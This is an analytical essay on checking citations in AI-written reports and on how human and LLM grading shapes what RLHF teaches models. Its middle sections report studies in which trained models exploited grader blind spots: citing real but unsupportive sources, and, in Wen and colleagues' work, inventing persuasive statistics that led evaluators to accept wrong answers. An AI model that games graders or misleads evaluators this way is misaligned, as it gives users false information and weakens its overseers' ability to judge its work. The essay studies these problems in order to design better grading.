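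Later results look better, but they measure different things. CiteEval, a 2025 method that grades citations on a scale, had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.22 for an older automatic method. A 2026 version of CiteGuard chose the right paper to cite for a passage 68% of the time, compared with 70% for people. In the CiteGuard study, an LLM judge without lookup tools had a recall of only 16 to 17%. These figures come from Rao and colleagues' review of the research. The comparison with and without tools is probably the most useful for anyone building a checker, since it suggests that the judge's access to the source matters a great deal.

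BibAgent scored nearly perfectly on open sources, but in Jeong's audit, two LLM judges agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the human grader. The test cases may explain the difference. Experts had validated BibAgent's miscitations, which tends to leave out ambiguous ones, while Jeong's judges graded whatever the models had written. Onweller and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of fact-checking models across 14 benchmarks, in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the models' rankings.

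Judges also have biases unrelated to the source. Onweller and colleagues list a preference for longer text, sensitivity to the order in which options appear, and a model's tendency to favour its own output. They don't name the judge they used, so readers can't tell whether it graded reports from its own family of models.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, random citations raised people's trust, and the mere presence of a citation might also sway a software judge. The studies of support judges described here don't test this. The risk should be greater when a judge grades a whole answer without opening any links than when it reads the claim beside the source text.

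### What is left for people to do

Software could shorten the search for fabricated references in the earlier example, where a person has one hour to check 40 citations. One citation is fabricated, 6 are unsupportive and 33 are sound. An existence checker with the *CiteAudit* system's real-world rates would flag about three references. Tracing those by hand at 5 minutes each would take 15 minutes, compared with 40 minutes to look up every title.

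An LLM judge that catches 80% of unsupportive sources and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones would flag 4.8 unsupportive sources and 6.6 sound ones on average. The person has 45 minutes left, enough to check 4.5 of these flags at 10 minutes each. Since 42% of the flags are right and the person recognises 80% of the unsupportive sources they check, they would confirm about 1.5 unsupportive sources.

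| Conditions | Time on support checks | Unsupportive sources caught (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, no software | 20 minutes | 0.25 |
| One hour, with software | 45 minutes | 1.5 |
| No time limit, person checks only the flags | 1 hour 54 minutes | 3.8 |
| No time limit, person checks every source | 6 hours 30 minutes | 4.8 |

In this example, software makes the person's hour six times as productive, but the person still has to read sources. On average, 1.2 of the roughly 28 citations the judge passes have unsupportive sources, and a person who checks only the flagged citations will miss them.

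Flags that a reference may not exist take less work to resolve because the checker can often ask the person who cited it. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, the publisher Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with concerning references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if the problem goes beyond a small proportion of its citations. When no author is available to ask, as in an audit of old papers, people still have to search. In *Testing Our Foundations*, software found no matching title for 239 of 904 candidate references, and the researchers called a reference fabricated only after repeated searches by hand.

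Rasheed and colleagues argue that the most laborious part of checking whether sources support an answer is tracing which passage backs which sentence. They propose that research agents record this link while writing, along with any evidence against the claim, and that developers measure how much effort an audit takes. The proposal is untested, but parts of it already exist. Anthropic offers developers a citation feature that returns the exact position of the cited text in a document. A reader who can jump to the passage skips most of the searching but must still decide whether it supports the claim.

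Adding a second model to review the first helps less than one might expect. Rasheed and colleagues note that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they can confirm that a report matches its notes but miss an error in the notes.

Someone also has to check the judge, and reading its explanations is a poor way to do it. Onweller and colleagues' relevance judge explains each verdict, but in the CSIRO experiment, people who relied on a model's one-sided explanations missed more than half of the wrong statements. A proper check means opening the sources for a random sample of verdicts, including passes. If 5% of the judge's passes are wrong, a reviewer who samples 50 of them has an 8% chance of finding no errors. If a reviewer agrees with 90 of 100 sampled verdicts, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 83% to 94%.

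One person checking one paper can't test the judge, because a single document has too few citations. The tool's developer, or a library or publisher that uses the tool, would have to test the judge on many documents, and test it again when the judge model changes or the tool moves to a new field. The work per reader falls a lot if thousands of people share one well-tested judge. If nobody tests the judge, readers are trusting its verdict instead of the citation.

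## What do models learn when human graders catch only one of the errors?

Developers use human judgments to train chat assistants as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), graders compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices and score new answers. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) scaled the scores so that, when two answers differ by one point, graders are expected to prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time.

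The reward model's only evidence of quality is what graders preferred. An error they never notice costs the assistant nothing.

### From detection rates to incentives

If a grader deducts one point for each citation error they catch, the expected deduction for an error equals the chance that they catch it. In the earlier example, a checker with one hour and 40 citations caught 95% of fabricated references and about 4% of unsupportive sources. The expected deduction is therefore 0.95 points for a fabricated reference and about 0.04 for an unsupportive source.

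Suppose also that graders add 0.1 points for a claim that carries a citation. A model with no good source for a claim then scores highest by citing a real but unsupportive page, which earns 0.06 points on average. Leaving the claim uncited earns 0, and inventing a reference earns 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.85.

How far the model moves toward it depends on the training. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the starting model, because optimizing too hard for reward leads the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the ideal case, training multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the option's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table uses β = 0.2 and a model that starts equally likely to choose each option.

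| What graders do | Invents a reference | Cites an unsupportive source | Leaves the claim uncited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Catch 95% and 4%, no bonus for citing | Under 1% | 45% | 55% |
| Catch 95% and 4%, bonus of 0.1 | 1% | 57% | 42% |
| See the passage and catch 95% and 41%, bonus of 0.1 | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| Check nothing, bonus of 0.1 | 38% | 38% | 23% |

The values of the bonus and β are made up, so only the pattern matters. Unsupportive sources become more common even without a bonus, because the model has to do something else when it stops inventing references. The last row fits the argument poorly, since graders who check nothing reward both errors equally.

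People probably do favour answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous search-augmented models. They fitted a statistical model in which each feature of an answer raises or lowers its chance of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on their normalised scale would raise an even chance of winning to about 55%.

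For about 800 conversations, an LLM judge also sorted the citations by whether the page supported the claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of both kinds, so length may explain part of the correlation. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that the search engines with the highest usefulness ratings had the least precise citations.

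### Two early systems trained on cited answers

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to browse the web. It could add a reference only by quoting text that the software found on the open page, so it had no way to fabricate one. Contractors spent about ten minutes comparing each pair of answers, with the quoted passages beside them. Nakano and colleagues asked them whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim, but didn't require them to do their own research. The instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria for the overall rating.

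For most of the project, however, graders had to annotate every claim in only one comparison out of ten. In the others, they had to give only an overall rating, and the training used only that rating. Nakano and colleagues also tried making the reward model predict some of the detailed judgments, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Graders preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Its remaining false statements were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information rather than wild inventions. This fits the argument, but the graders weren't responsible for the absence of invented references, because the software had already ruled them out. Nakano and colleagues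 didn't test directly whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, because their graders struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. They also warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that graders will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

DeepMind's GopherCite put more weight on checking support (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Software forced every quotation to match its source word for word, and human graders decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed any further information, they were to mark the answer unsupported. The reward model learned to predict both the graders' preferences and whether an answer had passed both tests.

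On 115 factual questions, 50% of answers were both plausible and supported before reinforcement learning, and 61% were after it. Without reinforcement learning, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers gave 80%, close to the 83.5% for reference answers with human-selected evidence. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, reinforcement learning raised the share from 36% to 46%, and the share reached 67% when the reward model also picked the best of 16 answers.

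So training can improve support when graders see the passage and have to answer a question about it. The size of the gain is less certain, because the same kind of grader supplied the training data and scored the results. Any mistake these graders habitually miss would go unnoticed in both.

Graders accepted some answers that were untrue. On a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, they found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a supporting quote encourages this, since few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, and without such a page the system has nothing to quote for the true answer.

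### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to graders, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

The researchers trained one question-answering model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated hurried graders by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python, to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct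 judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

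Here, detection rates fell during training, whereas the table of incentives above assumes they stay fixed. With the first reward, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards, so the penalty for being wrong shrank.

The experiment is also evidence against the idea that training on human ratings stops models from making things up. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more persuasive. In one example, it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Evaluators could check the passage, but three minutes isn't long enough to search 5,000 tokens carefully. The invented evidence survived because the graders didn't catch it, which is also the proposed reason that unsupportive sources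 survive.

Wen and colleagues tested small models (7 billion parameters) that didn't search the web, and they measured whether answers were right, not whether citations supported them. Their result supports the general claim that models learn to exploit what graders miss, but it provides little evidence about which citation error a current system would make.

### Rewards that a language model computes

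Human grading of long cited reports is slow, and some recent systems use an LLM judge to score citations during training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent this way in *DEEPRUBRIC*. Half of the agent's reward is based on a list of criteria for what the report should cover, and a fifth is based on the report's citations. They adapted the citation part from *DR Tulu* (2025), an earlier agent whose system prompt contains the instruction to "never invent IDs" when citing search results.

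The judge gives each cited claim two scores. Recall is 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the source supports "some key points" of the claim and 0 otherwise. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a claim with a partly supporting source scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The instructions are lenient even about full support, since they count a claim as "fully supported" if the source backs most of its information. A factual claim with no citation scores 0.

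The average over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% is mostly mechanical, falling in proportion to the share of cited identifiers that match nothing the agent retrieved and rising slightly with the number of distinct valid citations, up to six. The next table applies these rules to a report with ten claims and ten sources, where nine are perfect and the tenth varies.

| The tenth claim | Citation reward |
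|---|---|
| Cites a source that fully supports it | 1.00 |
| Cites a source that partly supports it | 0.98 |
| Cites a real source that doesn't support it | 0.94 |
| Has no citation | 0.94 |
| Cites an invented identifier | 0.90 |

(The last row assumes that the judge finds no support in a nonexistent source.) An invented identifier lowers the reward most, and software catches it every time. An unsupportive source lowers the reward no more than leaving the claim uncited, and lowers it less when the judge wrongly accepts the source, as LLM judges sometimes do. So a model with no good source for a claim scores at least as well by attaching the closest real one as by leaving the claim uncited. Dropping the claim would restore the citation reward to 1.00 but could reduce the larger reward for coverage.

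These incentives are much better than those created by graders who catch 4% of unsupportive sources, and the agent's citations improved. On a benchmark of scientific questions, its citation precision rose from 83.9% to 91.5% after reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version without the citation reward, so they can't say how much of the gain came from that reward.

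Other developers have tried to close similar loopholes. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on agents that write peer reviews and rebuttals, describes a reward that deducts points when an agent has more than 3.5 citations per source, to discourage padding. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, gave a search agent credit for an intermediate finding only if it cited the finding correctly. They report better results and fewer shortcuts than with rewards for the final answer alone.

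### Can graders explain the pattern?

Recent search-augmented models fabricate few references but often cite unsupportive sources, as the argument predicts. But search tools alone could produce the same pattern, because models can copy real URLs from search results that match a claim's topic but not its details.

Models working from memory are a better test, because only training could have stopped them from inventing references. Commercial chat models, whose developers commonly train on human ratings, still invent many. Xu and colleagues' software rejected 51% of the references that GPT-5 listed. Either graders rarely looked up the references or training rarely included requests for them. In both cases, the 95% detection rate in the first step of the argument, which assumes a checker who looks up every title, is too high for ordinary grading.

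The 4% may also be wrong in the other direction, because it applies to someone who has to open and read each source, whereas WebGPT's and GopherCite's graders were shown the passage.

None of the training runs described here isolates the effect of what graders catch. A run that did would start several copies of one model with the same search tools and the same questions, and change only the grading:

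- Graders rate the answers without opening any sources.
- Graders also look up whether each source exists.
- Graders also read the relevant passage and judge support.

Experts with no time limit would then count the fabricated references, unsupportive sources and uncited claims that each copy produces. The models would have to write references as free text, because software that guarantees real links would hide any difference in fabrication. If the argument is right, the second copy should fabricate less than the first but have at least as many unsupportive sources, and the third should have fewer of both. If search explains everything, all three copies should make similar numbers of each error.

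The experts would need to check about 900 citations per copy to reliably tell a 15% rate of unsupportive sources from a 20% rate. At ten minutes per citation, that is 150 hours per copy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a pre-registered study of post-training (the stage that includes RLHF) and citation cues, so its results may bear on part of this question.

### Changing what graders catch

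One remedy is to show graders the passage. GopherCite's gains are the best evidence for it from a training run, and in the CSIRO experiment people who saw three passages caught an estimated 81% of wrong statements. In both WebGPT and GopherCite, though, the model chose the passage, so it could leave out a qualification, such as the 1980 letter's restriction to hospital patients. Software that picks the passage independently, or shows the paragraphs around the quotation, would make such omissions harder. Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest a second model that looks for evidence against the claim, but neither group tested one.

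Another option is to score existence and support separately. Software can check whether every reference exists, so the grader can spend the whole hour checking whether sources support the claims. In the 40-citation example, that allows six support checks instead of two and raises the detection rate for unsupportive sources from 4% to 12%. DeepRubric separates the two in its reward. *ATTRICITE* (2026) goes further with a small model that can only choose among papers it has retrieved from an index, so the reward depends entirely on whether it chose the paper that the original author cited. About one in six citations in medical journals has some error, so this reward will sometimes penalise a better choice. I know of no comparison between separate scores and a single overall score on the same model.

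Graders could also check a random sample of answers thoroughly. Reading all 39 real sources in an answer takes 6.5 hours, so a team that did this for one answer in 20 would spend about 20 minutes per answer on average and catch 4% of unsupportive sources overall, both the same as in the original example. The deduction for each error they find would have to be more than 20 times larger to match the deterrent for fabricated references. With deductions that large, a grader's occasional false alarm would substantially lower a good answer's score.

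Thorough checks provide accurate labels. A developer can use them to measure how many errors quicker grading misses, and to train a reward model on verdicts that time pressure hasn't distorted. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often. But every training example in that experiment had a correct label, and nobody has shown that correct labels on one in 20 would be enough. Wen and colleagues also warn that a developer who glances at a few outputs may be misled too, so the sample helps only if someone reads the sources.
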